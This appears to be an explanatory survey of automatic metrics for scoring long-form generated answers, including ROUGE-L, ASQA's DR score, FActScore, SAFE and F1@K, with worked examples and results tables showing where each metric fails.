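# Automatic scoring of long-form generated answers: factual correctness, fluency and agreement with human raters

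## Why long answers are hard to score

Automatic scoring uses a computer program to grade the answers that a question-answering system writes. Developers need these grades to tell whether each change improved the system, and human graders are too slow to provide them. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) asked volunteers to choose between two paragraph-length answers, which took about two minutes per pair. At that pace, judging one pair of answers for each of the 1,507 questions in their validation set (questions held back from training to test a system) would take about fifty hours.

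Programs can grade short answers reasonably well, but long-form answers are harder to grade. A long-form answer is a paragraph or more, written by a model or a person, in response to a question that can't be answered with a single word or name. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (2024), a survey of question-answering datasets, gives the example "How does my car engine work?" Two good mechanics would answer it in different words, in a different order, and probably with different facts.

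### From exact match to word overlap

Most automatic scores compare the generated answer with a reference answer that people wrote or approved. The simplest comparison is exact match, which ignores capitalization, punctuation and articles, and counts the generated answer as correct only if the remaining text is identical to a reference. This works for a question about the capital of Peru, but it can fail when a model replies in a full sentence. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995", a correct answer that exact match scores as zero because the reference is "1995".

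A less strict comparison counts shared words. Precision is the share of words in the generated answer that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of words in the reference that also occur in the generated answer. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), an average that stays close to the lower of the two. The Jordan sentence has seven words after "the" is removed, so its precision is 1/7 and its recall is 1, which gives it a low F1 of 0.25 even though the answer is correct.

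Exact match underrates wordy systems most. Kamalloo and colleagues checked by hand what twelve systems answered to 301 questions. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model from 2022, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement. When its prompt included 64 sample questions and answers, the same model ranked eleventh of the twelve by exact match and first by human judgement. Long answers are even harder to score this way, because nobody can list every acceptable paragraph about car engines, for example, whereas someone could at least try to list every acceptable reply to the short-answer questions in this study.

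### ROUGE-L, step by step

Researchers have usually scored paragraphs with ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score borrowed from the evaluation of summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the generated answer and the reference, allowing gaps. If that sequence has L words, the generated answer n words and the reference m words, then precision is L/n, recall is L/m, and F1 is 2L/(n + m). Papers on long answers usually report this F1, often multiplied by 100.

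An invented reference has twelve words: "The engineer Anna Holt built the lighthouse at Port Ellery in 1871." A model writes "Anna Holt built the old lighthouse at Port Ellery in 1871", which has eleven words. All but "old" are in the shared sequence, so L is 10 and the score is 20/23, or 0.87. If the model writes 1781 instead of 1871, the shared sequence loses one word and the score falls to 18/23, or 0.78.

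| Generated answer | True? | L | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Holt built the old lighthouse at Port Ellery in 1871 | Yes | 10 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Anna Holt built the old lighthouse at Port Ellery in 1781 | No | 9 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Port Ellery got its lighthouse in 1871, the work of Anna Holt | Yes | 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The false answer still scores much higher than the true rewording. Writing "near" for "at" would have lowered the score exactly as much as the wrong date did, because the formula gives every word the same weight. In longer texts, the loss is even smaller. If the answer and reference are both 130 words long, one wrong date lowers the score by 1/130, or less than 0.01. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) gives a similar example about Apollo 11, in which a wrong answer that keeps the reference's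 phrases outscores a correct paraphrase.

Answer length also distorts ROUGE scores. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of methods for detecting false model output, found this to be the most frequent kind of ROUGE error. When the reference is as short as "1813", a full sentence with the right year gets a low score. Responses of more than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) consistently scored below the study's pass mark of 0.3, whether or not they were true.

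### Adequacy and fluency

ROUGE-L gives a single score for two qualities that a reader would distinguish, correct content and wording that resembles what a person would write. Machine translation researchers had long asked people to rate these separately. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) traces the idea back to 1966, but the usual names, adequacy and fluency, come from evaluations that the US defence research agency ARPA ran in the early 1990s.

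In 1992 the organisers of the ARPA machine translation evaluations asked panels of professional translators to grade machine output as if a human translator had written it. Such panels were hard to assemble, and getting them to agree was harder. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) describes the replacement, which needed only literate English speakers. To rate adequacy, meaning whether the content is right, each rater read a professional translation in fragments, usually shorter than a sentence, and judged how much of the information in each fragment the machine's version contained. To rate fluency, meaning whether the text reads well, the same rater judged each sentence of the machine's version as English, without looking at the professional translation and so without knowing whether the content was accurate.

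On French news in January 1994, the commercial system XLT scored 0.55 for fluency and 0.79 for adequacy, on a scale from 0 to 1. IBM's experimental system Candide scored 0.52 and 0.64. Candide's English was nearly as fluent as XLT's, but it lost a good deal more of the meaning.

Raters may find it hard to judge meaning and fluency separately, though. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, used two five-point scales, one for how much of the meaning was kept, from "none" to "all", and one for fluency, from "incomprehensible" to "flawless English". Scores on the two scales correlated so highly that Callison-Burch and colleagues wondered whether the distinction was false. They also pointed out that raters had no guidance on how to quantify meaning, or on how many grammatical errors separated one level from the next. Without such guidance,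 some raters may have scored their overall impression on both scales.

The translation workshops soon moved to rankings, and later to one score per segment. Recent work leans back towards two scores. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* shows that past some point a system can gain accuracy only by losing naturalness, and vice versa. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) concludes from this that no single number is a sufficient summary, and cites evidence that fluency affects users' trust independently of adequacy. This effect on trust seems to matter even more for answers than for translations, since people who ask a question often cannot check the reply.

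Long answers are harder to score than translations in one respect, because the source text determines what a translation should say, but a question about car engines doesn't determine what the answer should include.

### ELI5 and the copied question

*ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first large collection of questions with long-form answers. It contains 272,000 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where users ask for explanations that a small child could follow. Answers average 130 words, compared with about three in SQuAD, a widely used short-answer collection. The reference answer is the one Reddit users voted highest, and 63% of the threads have at least one other answer that also met the voting threshold.

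Fan and colleagues scored their systems with ROUGE and also asked people about fluency and accuracy separately. Raters found a system that copied sentences from web pages about as fluent as one that wrote its own. But when Fan and colleagues checked a sample against the source documents, 40% of the copied answers were accurate and only 19% of the written ones were fully accurate. ROUGE-L was nonetheless higher for the written answers (23.1 to 17.5). The written answers were also more often relevant (84% to 68%), and raters preferred them in 57% of comparisons. Fan and colleagues warned that ROUGE could not rank a system that copies against one that writes, but they still recommended that future work report it.

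Two years later, Krishna and colleagues had the top system on a public ELI5 leaderboard. To test how meaningful their lead was, they scored two kinds of text that don't answer the question: the question itself copied five times, and a random training-set answer to a different question. As an upper bound, they scored the longest human answer to each question against the other human answers. The table compares these scores with those of their own system and two earlier ones, RAG and BART + DPR, which both write answers from retrieved Wikipedia passages.

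| Answer | ROUGE-L (× 100), validation set |
|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 |
| Random training answer | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 |
| Question copied five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |

On the separate test questions, answers that only repeated the question scored 16.9, slightly below BART + DPR (17.4) and above RAG (14.1). *Evaluating text generation*, a set of course slides (Iyyer, 2024), gives an example of such an answer, which repeats "Why are almost all boats white?" over and over.

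The trick works because a paragraph about white boats will contain "boats", "white" and "are" many times, so a text that repeats those words is bound to share a long ordered sequence with it. Longer answers also score higher. When Krishna and colleagues cut their own system's answers short, the scores dropped. Extra words therefore lower the score when the reference is "1813" and raise it when the reference is a paragraph, regardless of whether they are true.

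The result for human answers is arguably stronger evidence against ROUGE-L than the result for the copied question. The system scored three ROUGE-L points higher than the longest human answer, but volunteers who compared the two preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%, with the rest ties. They said afterwards that both answers were often fluent and similar in style, but that one eventually went off topic.

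There is a reason to think the human ceiling of 21.2 is too low. Reddit users can read the earlier answers before adding their own, and may avoid repeating them, so human answers on ELI5 probably overlap less than independent ones would. This does not rescue ROUGE-L, since the copied question got 20.0 against human answers from the same threads. Krishna and colleagues put the failure down to the length of the answers and the huge range of acceptable ones. Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022), in *ASQA*, make a related complaint: ELI5 questions are so general that nobody can define objective criteria for a good answer. Over pairs of human answers to the same ELI5 question they measured an average ROUGE-L of 16.9. (The table's scores run higher partly because the program keeps the best match among several references.)

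Researchers still use ROUGE-L to score long answers. Xian, Fan and Zhang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, observe that most evaluations of long answers still rely on matching strings or short runs of words. *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG* (2026) reports ROUGE-L, but only as a measure of surface similarity. Two of its systems searched for evidence in effectively the same way, and the paper attributes the difference in their ROUGE-L scores mainly to the wording of the final answer.

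The main newer option is the LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score an answer or choose the better of two. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, report that these judges often agree with people better than word-overlap scores do, but warn that they may give high marks to polished answers with false content.

### Two ways for an answer to fail

That warning describes fluent false answers, the first failure that any score for long answers has to catch. In an example from Kamalloo and colleagues, InstructGPT was asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975 and answered Jack Nicholson, in detailed and natural prose, but Nicholson won in 1976. In an answer about white boats, the leaderboard system of Krishna and colleagues wrote that many boats have "an airbreathing function" that helps them stay afloat, in the same easy tone as the rest of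 the answer.

The second failure is an accurate answer that is hard to read. Fan and colleagues' copying system began its explanation of how jellyfish manage without brains with "But none of these hypotheses make much sense for a jellyfish", though it had not mentioned any hypotheses. It then said twice that jellyfish have no brain, in sentences plainly taken from different pages. A check on facts alone would pass most of this answer. Stelmakh and colleagues designed the DR score to catch both failures with one number, and they kept ROUGE-L as half of it.

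## The DR score: one number for facts and wording

To address their complaint about ELI5, Stelmakh and colleagues built ASQA (Answer Summaries for Questions which are Ambiguous), a collection of questions for which people can list what a good answer must contain. Its 6,316 questions each ask for a simple fact but have several correct answers, depending on what the question means. For example, "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" has two correct answers because a revolution that summer replaced Charles X with Louis-Philippe I.

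### Ambiguous questions and their answers

The questions come from AmbigQA, an earlier collection in which annotators rewrote each ambiguous question as several specific ones, each with a short answer. For the French question, these ask who ruled until 2 August 1830 and who ruled after 9 August. Stelmakh and colleagues left out 417 questions with more than six specific versions, which would be hard to cover in one coherent paragraph. They also left out 474 questions because their own annotators doubted the lists of specific versions.

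A list of two kings doesn't help much unless the reader knows why there are two, so 27 annotators wrote reference answers that had to contain every short answer, explain where the ambiguity comes from, read fluently and draw on Wikipedia. Before starting, they studied the instructions, went through their mistakes in a video session and took a five-question exam. They spent about 15 minutes on each question. Training questions have one reference answer each, and the 1,963 questions held back for development and testing have two each. The references average 65 words.

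An ambiguous question can be broken into specific questions, and someone who has read a good answer should be able to answer each of them. A program can therefore check correctness by going through the specific questions one by one and counting how many can be answered correctly from the text.

ASQA's references are also much more alike than ELI5's. ROUGE-L between two annotators' answers to the same question averages 49.6 for ASQA and 16.9 for ELI5. Part of the difference comes from the set-up, since both ASQA annotators worked from the same list and a program warned them if they left out a short answer. Stelmakh and colleagues admit that the shared list may inflate the agreement, but it probably isn't the main cause. When they asked people to answer 200 of the questions without the list, those answers still scored 42.2 against whichever of the two references matched better.

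### The score, step by step

The simplest measure on ASQA, STR-EM (string exact match), is the share of the short answers that appear word for word in the generated answer, averaged over all questions. It measures fact recall, the share of expected facts that the answer includes, but ignores context. One system, asked when "under God" was added to the US Pledge of Allegiance, wrote a history of the pledge that never mentioned those words. The history did include June 14, 1954, the short answer to two of the five specific questions, so its STR-EM would be 40%.

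Disambig-F1 takes context into account by using a reading model. This is RoBERTa, a language model trained on SQuAD 2.0, where the task is to pick out the phrase in a passage that answers a question, or to report that there is none. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each specific question, the reading model gets the generated answer as its passage and picks out a short answer.
2. A program compares this phrase with the correct short answer by F1 on shared words, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles.
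3. It averages these F1 values over the specific versions of one ambiguous question.
4. It averages the results over all the ambiguous questions.

With N ambiguous questions, nₖ specific versions of question k, ŷ for the phrase picked out and y for the correct one, the formula is:

Disambig-F1 = (1/N) Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ F1(ŷₖᵢ, yₖᵢ)

Because of step 3, a question with six specific versions counts no more than a question with two.

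For wording, Stelmakh and colleagues compute ROUGE-L against both references and keep the higher value. The DR score (for Disambiguation-ROUGE) is the geometric mean of the two measures:

DR = √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L)

DR uses the geometric mean to penalise systems that raise one measure by sacrificing the other. It is calculated from a system's averages on the two measures over the whole question set. A system with 40 on both gets a DR of 40. One with 78 and 2 has the same ordinary average, but its DR is only 12.5. The formula leaves out STR-EM because it measures the same thing as Disambig-F1.

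Suppose a model answers the question about France with "In 1830 King Charles X ruled France, the crown having passed to him in 1824." The reference answer, invented for this example, is "In 1830 Charles X ruled France until the July Revolution forced him to abdicate in August, and Louis-Philippe I became king a week later."

For the ruler until 2 August, the reading model picks out "King Charles X", and the correct short answer is "Charles X". Precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.8. For the ruler after 9 August, the model finds no answer, so F1 is 0. The average F1 is 0.4, or 40 on a scale of 100.

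The answer has 15 words and the reference 25, counting Louis-Philippe as two. The longest sequence they share has nine words, so ROUGE-L is 18/40, or 45. If the second reference gives a lower value, it doesn't count. DR is then √(40 × 45) = 42.4.

### What the first systems scored

Most of the systems that Stelmakh and colleagues tested use T5, a Google language model that they trained further on ASQA. T5 answered either from its training alone or with Wikipedia passages found by a search system called JPR. For comparison, they also scored JPR's top passage on its own, the ambiguous question repeated eight times, and answers by people. In the "full notes" version, T5 received the specific questions, the short answers and the annotators' source passages.

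| Answers (development set) | Words | STR-EM | Disambig-F1 | ROUGE-L | DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question repeated eight times | 72 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 15.3 | 1.5 |
| T5 from memory | 63 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 31.0 | 15.1 |
| Top JPR passage, unedited | 197 | 45.0 | 25.8 | 27.9 | 26.9 |
| T5 with one passage | 63 | 33.6 | 21.2 | 36.5 | 27.9 |
| T5 with five passages | 72 | 41.0 | 26.4 | 39.2 | 32.1 |
| People without the list | 74 | 51.8 | 39.0 | 42.2 | 40.6 |
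| T5 with full notes | 83 | 88.7 | 59.2 | 46.6 | 52.5 |
| People with the list | 65 | 98.4 | 77.4 | 49.4 | 61.8 |

(For T5 with full notes and for people with the list, ROUGE-L uses only one reference, which puts them at a slight disadvantage.)

Repeating the question as the answer beat real systems on ELI5, but on ASQA it comes last even on ROUGE-L. This is presumably because ASQA references are similar enough to one another that real answers resemble them too. The repeated question also has a Disambig-F1 of nearly zero, which pulls its DR score down to 1.5.

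ROUGE-L penalises the unedited passage for its length. The passage beats T5 with one passage on Disambig-F1, 25.8 to 21.2, but is three times as long. Against a 65-word reference, a 197-word text cannot score above 50 on ROUGE-L even if it contains the whole reference, because at most a third of its words can match. As a result, the passage's DR score is one point below the T5 system's. Papakostas and Papadopoulou (2023) saw the same effect in *Model Analysis & Evaluation for Ambiguous Question Answering* when they submitted one, three and then five passages from another search system, DPR. As the text grew from about 100 to over 500 words, Disambig-F1 rose from 17.5 to 25.7, while ROUGE-L fell from 31.4 to 16.4 and DR from 23.5 to 20.5.

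### False statements and the reading model

Disambig-F1 measures only recall, so it doesn't check whether the rest of the answer is true. Stelmakh and colleagues point this out but give two reasons why false additions should still lower the DR score. Extra text lowers ROUGE-L, and extra names may cause the reading model to pick the wrong phrase.

Some variations on the invented answer about France show how small the penalty can be, assuming the reading model still extracts Charles X and returns any named successor as its second answer.

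| Invented answer | Change is true? | Disambig-F1 | ROUGE-L | DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | – | 40 | 45.0 | 42.4 |
| 1824 changed to 1814 | No | 40 | 45.0 | 42.4 |
| Added: "Napoleon III replaced him in August." | No | 40 | 43.5 | 41.7 |
| Added: "He was crowned at Reims Cathedral." | Yes | 40 | 39.1 | 39.6 |
| Added: "Louis-Philippe I replaced him in August." | Yes | 90 | 51.1 | 67.8 |

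Adding the missing king raises the score by 25 points, but adding a false one lowers it by less than a point. The wrong year doesn't change the score, since no specific question covers it and neither year is in the reference. The true sentence about Reims lowers the score more than the false one about Napoleon III because it shares no words with the reference. So ROUGE-L penalises additions for being unlike the reference, whether or not they are true.

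An actual answer from T5 with five passages shows how hard scoring can be. The question was who won the mayoral race in St. Petersburg, Florida. The answer described a 2016 election that never happened, named the loser, Rick Baker, as the winner in 2017, and in the next sentence had Rick Kriseman defeating Baker that same year. Whether Disambig-F1 penalises the contradiction depends on which sentence the reading model takes its answer from. STR-EM would also give credit for Kriseman's 2013 win, which the answer never mentions.

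The argument about distraction is weaker than the one about length. Stelmakh and colleagues expect distracting names to stop a system from gaming Disambig-F1 by listing short answers without context, but they didn't test this. Their results for retrieved text suggest that adding words generally raises the score. Five unedited JPR passages together score about 45 on Disambig-F1, more than the 39.0 of people who wrote without the list. The additional facts in those passages evidently raised the score more than the distractions lowered it.

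The reading model also makes mistakes on good answers. The annotators' references contain 98.4% of the short answers word for word, yet they score only 77.4 on Disambig-F1. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute this gap to differences between ASQA's paragraphs and the passages in SQuAD 2.0, and to interference from the other short answers. They argue that such errors lower all systems' scores without changing their ranking, citing a small human study in which Disambig-F1 agreed almost perfectly with human counts of answered questions.

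Later results partly support that reply. *MARCH* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2025) ran four methods on ASQA with recent language models. The best method scored 91.2 on STR-EM but only 48.8 on Disambig-F1, a gap twice as wide as the one for the annotators' references. The four methods still ranked in the same order on both measures. Without a human check of these answers, it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from errors by the reading model and how much from short answers that appear in the wrong context.

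### One list among several

Even a perfect reading model would still check answers against one particular list. *Query Refinement Prompts for Closed-Book Long-Form Question Answering* (Amplayo, Webster and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "What do you call animals live in water?" ASQA's reference distinguishes marine animals from aquatic animals in general. PaLM, a large Google language model, instead sorted them into fish, marine mammals and amphibians by whether they have gills, lungs or both. Amplayo and colleagues count this as another correct reading of the question. When they told PaLM which distinction ASQA expected, its DR score rose from 29.6 to as much as 38.4.

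That effect is bigger than the difference between T5 with one passage and T5 with five. People seem to face the same problem. Those who wrote without the list scored 21 DR points below those who had it, though the first group also had no special training for the task.

Some of the specific questions are odd, too. Papakostas and Papadopoulou object to "What kind of car won the Daytona 500 this year?", which ASQA treats as ambiguous between several past years. They also show an answer about when the character Callie arrives in *Grey's Anatomy*. The answer correctly places her introduction in season two and her star billing in season three, but it matches none of the four short answers, which are exact dates and episode titles.

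### ROUGE-L as a measure of fluency

ROUGE-L is the half of DR meant to capture fluency, but it measures fluency poorly. Volunteers and editors have polished most Wikipedia passages, whereas T5's output is less polished and sometimes repeats whole sentences. Raters in the human study found the top JPR passage the most fluent of the machine answers they saw, yet it scored lower on ROUGE-L than T5 from memory (27.9 against 31.0).

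ROUGE-L seems to reward answers of about the right length in the annotators' usual style. Papakostas and Papadopoulou gave several models three random Wikipedia passages in place of relevant ones. For BART-base, a small language model, ROUGE-L fell only from 33.9 to 29.8, while Disambig-F1 fell from 16.5 to 3.5. The model had apparently learned the form of an ASQA answer well enough to reproduce it with almost none of the facts. T5-base had not, and its ROUGE-L dropped to 20.5. BART-base's DR score did reflect the missing facts, falling from 23.7 to 10.3, but mainly because of the drop in Disambig-F1.

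Rewarding a familiar form in this way puts models that learn the task from a handful of examples at a disadvantage. The same group of annotators wrote every reference to the same template, and a system trained on thousands of their answers can learn that template. Amplayo and colleagues compare two answers about who landed the first 900, a two-and-a-half-turn spin, on a skateboard. T5's answer follows the reference nearly phrase by phrase, then adds two sentences about another skater. PaLM's answer gives the same two candidates in three short sentences and is "arguably more readable", but its ROUGE-L is much lower. After training on the full collection, PaLM overtook T5 with five passages on Disambig-F1 (27.8 to 26.4) but scored lower on ROUGE-L (37.4 to 39.2), and the two tied at 32.1 on DR.

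Stelmakh and colleagues defend ROUGE-L mainly on the grounds that it keeps answers concise. They add that it may agree better with human judgement once systems get more of the facts right. The retrieved passages support the first point well, but a cap on length would also keep answers concise, without penalising a good paraphrase. If conciseness is the real reason for including ROUGE-L, then DR measures fact recall and length, with some credit for resembling the references, and "fluency" may be a misleading name for the second half.

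### How later work used the score

For a year or two, DR was the usual headline number on ASQA. *PreWoMe* (2023) repeats the formula unchanged. *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions* (Sun, Cohen and Salakutinov, 2023) reached 35.6 by giving T5 ready-made specific questions and answers along with the retrieved passages. *Tree of Clarifications* (2023) reached 36.6 with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which first split the ambiguous question into a tree of specific ones. In the same paper, Kim, Kim and colleagues also noticed that T5 answering from memory nearly matched large language models on ROUGE-L but scored less than a third as high on Disambig-F1.

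These results are hard to compare because two sets of figures have been published for the original systems. T5 with five passages has a ROUGE-L of 39.2 and a DR of 32.1 in the tables of Stelmakh et al. and Amplayo et al., but 43.0 and 33.7 in those of Kim et al. and Sun et al. Disambig-F1 is 26.4 in all four. Sun et al. retrained the system and also got a ROUGE-L of 43.0, so the groups may have computed ROUGE-L differently. The discrepancy changes DR by 1.6 points, almost as much as the 1.9 points by which Sun et al. improved on the baseline.

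Some newer work keeps only the factual half of DR. Park and colleagues built a collection of ambiguous questions that take several steps of reasoning. They leave out ROUGE-L and report STR-EM, Disambig-F1 and the average of the two. They also have an LLM judge rate each answer from 0 to 5.

The name DR has also been used for a different formula. *Disco-RAG* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) expands DR as "Disambiguation Recall", credits it to Stelmakh and colleagues, and defines it as the share of a question's reference answers that the generated answer contains. This definition is close to STR-EM and uses neither the reading model nor ROUGE-L.

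The numbers Liu and colleagues report don't fit this definition very well. One of their systems has 42.0 for exact match and 32.8 for DR, but if both columns counted short answers found in the text, the two figures should be about equal. If DR is instead the original geometric mean, the system's ROUGE-L of 42.3 implies a Disambig-F1 of 32.8² / 42.3, or about 25. T5 with five passages had a similar Disambig-F1 and STR-EM in 2022. Liu and colleagues also say they followed the official evaluation protocol, so they may have used the original calculation and described it wrongly. Anyone who applies their printed formula would get scores that can't be compared with the 36.6 of Kim and colleagues in the same column.

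## Scoring the facts: what is missing and what is false

Disambig-F1, the factual half of the DR score, rises with the facts an answer contains but barely falls when the answer also contains false statements. Later work mostly measures omissions and errors separately. Omissions lower fact recall, which is measured against a list of what belongs in the answer. Errors lower factual precision, the share of the answer's claims that are supported by a source such as Wikipedia or the web. A claim is a short statement that someone can check by itself.

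### Lists of required points

People can write the list of facts an answer should contain, as annotators did for ASQA, where each question has a handful of short answers. The list is harder to write for a question like "How does my car engine work?", because good mechanics would choose different facts. One remedy is to collect points from several people or language models, merge the duplicates, and decide whether to keep points that only one contributor listed. Concise answers score poorly if the merged list is long, but shortening it can leave out good points, which then earn no credit.

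VeriFact (2025) takes its reference facts from both people and language models. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) score only precision because, they argue, compiling a list of reference facts adds subjective choices.

Given a list of required points, a matcher checks which ones the answer contains. Searching for the exact words takes little compute but misses paraphrases. An entailment model can catch them because it predicts whether one text must be true if another is. For example, "Each cylinder has a plug whose spark sets the petrol vapour alight" entails the required point "A spark ignites the fuel", though a search for the exact words would miss it. "Engines burn fuel" doesn't entail that point, because it leaves out the spark.

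*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) builds a matcher of this kind into ALCE, a benchmark for answers that cite their sources. ALCE draws on three collections and measures recall differently for each. On ASQA, it checks whether the short answers appear word for word in the generated answer. On QAMPARI, where questions ask for lists such as the films Gong Li appears in, five correct items earn full recall, since users often want only a few examples.

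ELI5 has no short answers to look for, so InstructGPT reduces each reference answer to three claims. An entailment model called TRUE then checks whether the generated answer entails each claim. An answer that entails two of the three has a claim recall of 2/3.

Scores on this measure are low. ChatGPT reached 12.0% with five retrieved passages and 18.6% with none, a difference Gao and colleagues attribute to irrelevant passages distracting it. The three claims come from one Reddit user's explanation, and a good answer that explains the topic differently will entail few of them, so a score of 12% doesn't mean that 88% of the content was missing or wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the claims may not cover all possible answers. Raters gave the ELI5 answers they saw between 3.5 and 3.6 out of 5 for usefulness.

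The paper also reports that claim recall measures correctness more accurately than earlier metrics. Its main human study tested the same entailment model on a related task, deciding whether cited passages fully support a sentence. The model agreed with people 85.1% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This is only indirect evidence for claim recall, where the model looks for a claim in a generated answer rather than in a source passage.

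### Precision, claim by claim

Precision starts from the answer itself. Most programs that measure it follow four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. It rewrites each claim so that a reader can understand it alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
3. A search program looks for evidence in a fixed collection or on the web.
4. A model compares each claim with the evidence and labels it supported or unsupported.

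If the answer makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them, factual precision is P = S/T.

The invented sentence "Anna Holt built the old lighthouse at Port Ellery in 1781" contains two main claims, that Holt built the lighthouse and that it dates from 1781. Only the first is true, so precision is 0.5. The true rewording, "Port Ellery got its lighthouse in 1871, the work of Anna Holt", scores 1.0. ROUGE-L ranked them in the opposite order, with 0.78 for the first sentence and 0.33 for the rewording.

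Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, established the procedure of scoring a text fact by fact. They asked language models for biographies and checked each fact against Wikipedia. They scored facts rather than whole sentences because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A system's FActScore is its precision, the share of its facts that are supported, averaged over the prompts it answers, so refusals don't affect the score.

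The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these conditions. Min and colleagues say the score doesn't apply to explanations of contested subjects, which don't meet them.

The first step was to collect human labels. InstructGPT drafted a list of facts from each generated biography of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, and annotators corrected the list. Other annotators then marked each fact as supported, unsupported or irrelevant to the prompt. The process cost about $4 per biography. Two people labelled a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the system that generated the biography.

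Irrelevant facts lowered a system's score. Perplexity AI, which searches the web, often copied search results that had little to do with the person. It scored 71.5%, but would have scored about 85% if irrelevant facts had been left out of the total.

Min and colleagues then replaced the annotators with language models. The table compares human scores with those from three automatic versions. The last version uses LLaMA, a Meta language model, and accepts a fact only if it also passes a second test, which hides each word of the fact in turn and estimates how likely that word is, given the source.

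| Who judges the facts | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT without passages | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| LLaMA with passages and second test | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |

Without passages to check them against, ChatGPT accepted most of the false statements in its own biographies. With passages, both remaining versions of the scorer ranked the three systems correctly. Min and colleagues advertise an error below 2%, but the error is that low only with the best version for each system. The LLaMA version's score is almost exact for ChatGPT but ten points too low for Perplexity.

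The error is also measured on average scores, where opposite mistakes cancel. ChatGPT was better than LLaMA at judging individual facts, but it erred mostly in one direction, by accepting facts that Wikipedia didn't support. LLaMA made more mistakes, but they balanced out. A developer could use either to rank systems, but should be wary of using either to find which sentence in an answer is false.

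### From biographies to other topics

Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) in 2024, along with LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics. SAFE checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. It also adds steps to replace vague references with names and to discard claims irrelevant to the prompt.

Some text can't be checked, however good the search engine. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) pointed out in *VERISCORE* that FActScore and SAFE treat every claim as verifiable, though many answers contain advice, opinions and hypothetical examples. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which *VeriFastScore* (2025) defines as claims that describe a single event or state, with whatever details of time, place or relation a reader needs to identify it. In the lighthouse example, "old" would probably not qualify.

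VeriScore reads the surrounding sentences while it extracts a claim, so it needs no separate rewriting step. Song and colleagues also dropped SAFE's relevance check. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), they did so because the check also threw out many verifiable claims.

Song and colleagues found that people judged the claims VeriScore extracted to be more sensible than those from competing methods across eight kinds of long text. This supports the extraction step but gives little evidence of whether the labels are right. They also found that a model's score on one task, such as biographies, does not necessarily predict its score on another, such as long-form questions.

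Both methods look weaker at labelling claims. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested them on FaStFact-Bench, a collection of model answers with human labels for each claim. SAFE accepted 66% of the claims that people had labelled unsupported, and VeriScore accepted 50%.

### F1@K: a penalty for saying too little

FActScore measures only precision, so a model can raise its score by refusing hard questions or by stating only the few facts most likely to be correct. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision on biographies, but GPT-4 gave 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT gave 37. Min and colleagues therefore recommended publishing the share of refusals and the average number of facts alongside the score.

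SAFE combines precision with a target number of supported claims, K, and VeriScore does the same:

P = S / T

R_K = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K), or 0 if S = 0

Suppose one answer makes 20 claims, 16 of them supported, and another makes 4 claims, all supported. The short answer has higher precision, but the long one scores much higher with K = 32.

| Answer | Precision | Recall at K = 32 | F1@32 | F1@4 |
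|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 claims, 16 supported | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 4 claims, all supported | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

At K = 4 the short answer again scores higher, and at K = 5 the two tie. The choice of K also affects the scores of real systems. In results that *HalluLens* (2025) cites, Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had the highest precision of the models tested (92.8%) but an F1@64 of only 73.5. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest score at K = 64, with 95.0, but scored only 66.4 at K = 178.

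LongFact bases K on the length of answer that people prefer. VeriScore uses a median, which *Only Say What You Know* (2026) defines as the median number of supported claims across all the models' answers in a domain. K then depends on which models are compared. Amatya and colleagues scored one set of biographies with K taken from different groups of models. K was 5 for a group that included five versions of a system that answers in a few words, and 29 for a single model on its own. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, scored 0.44 with K = 5 and 0.33 with K = 29.

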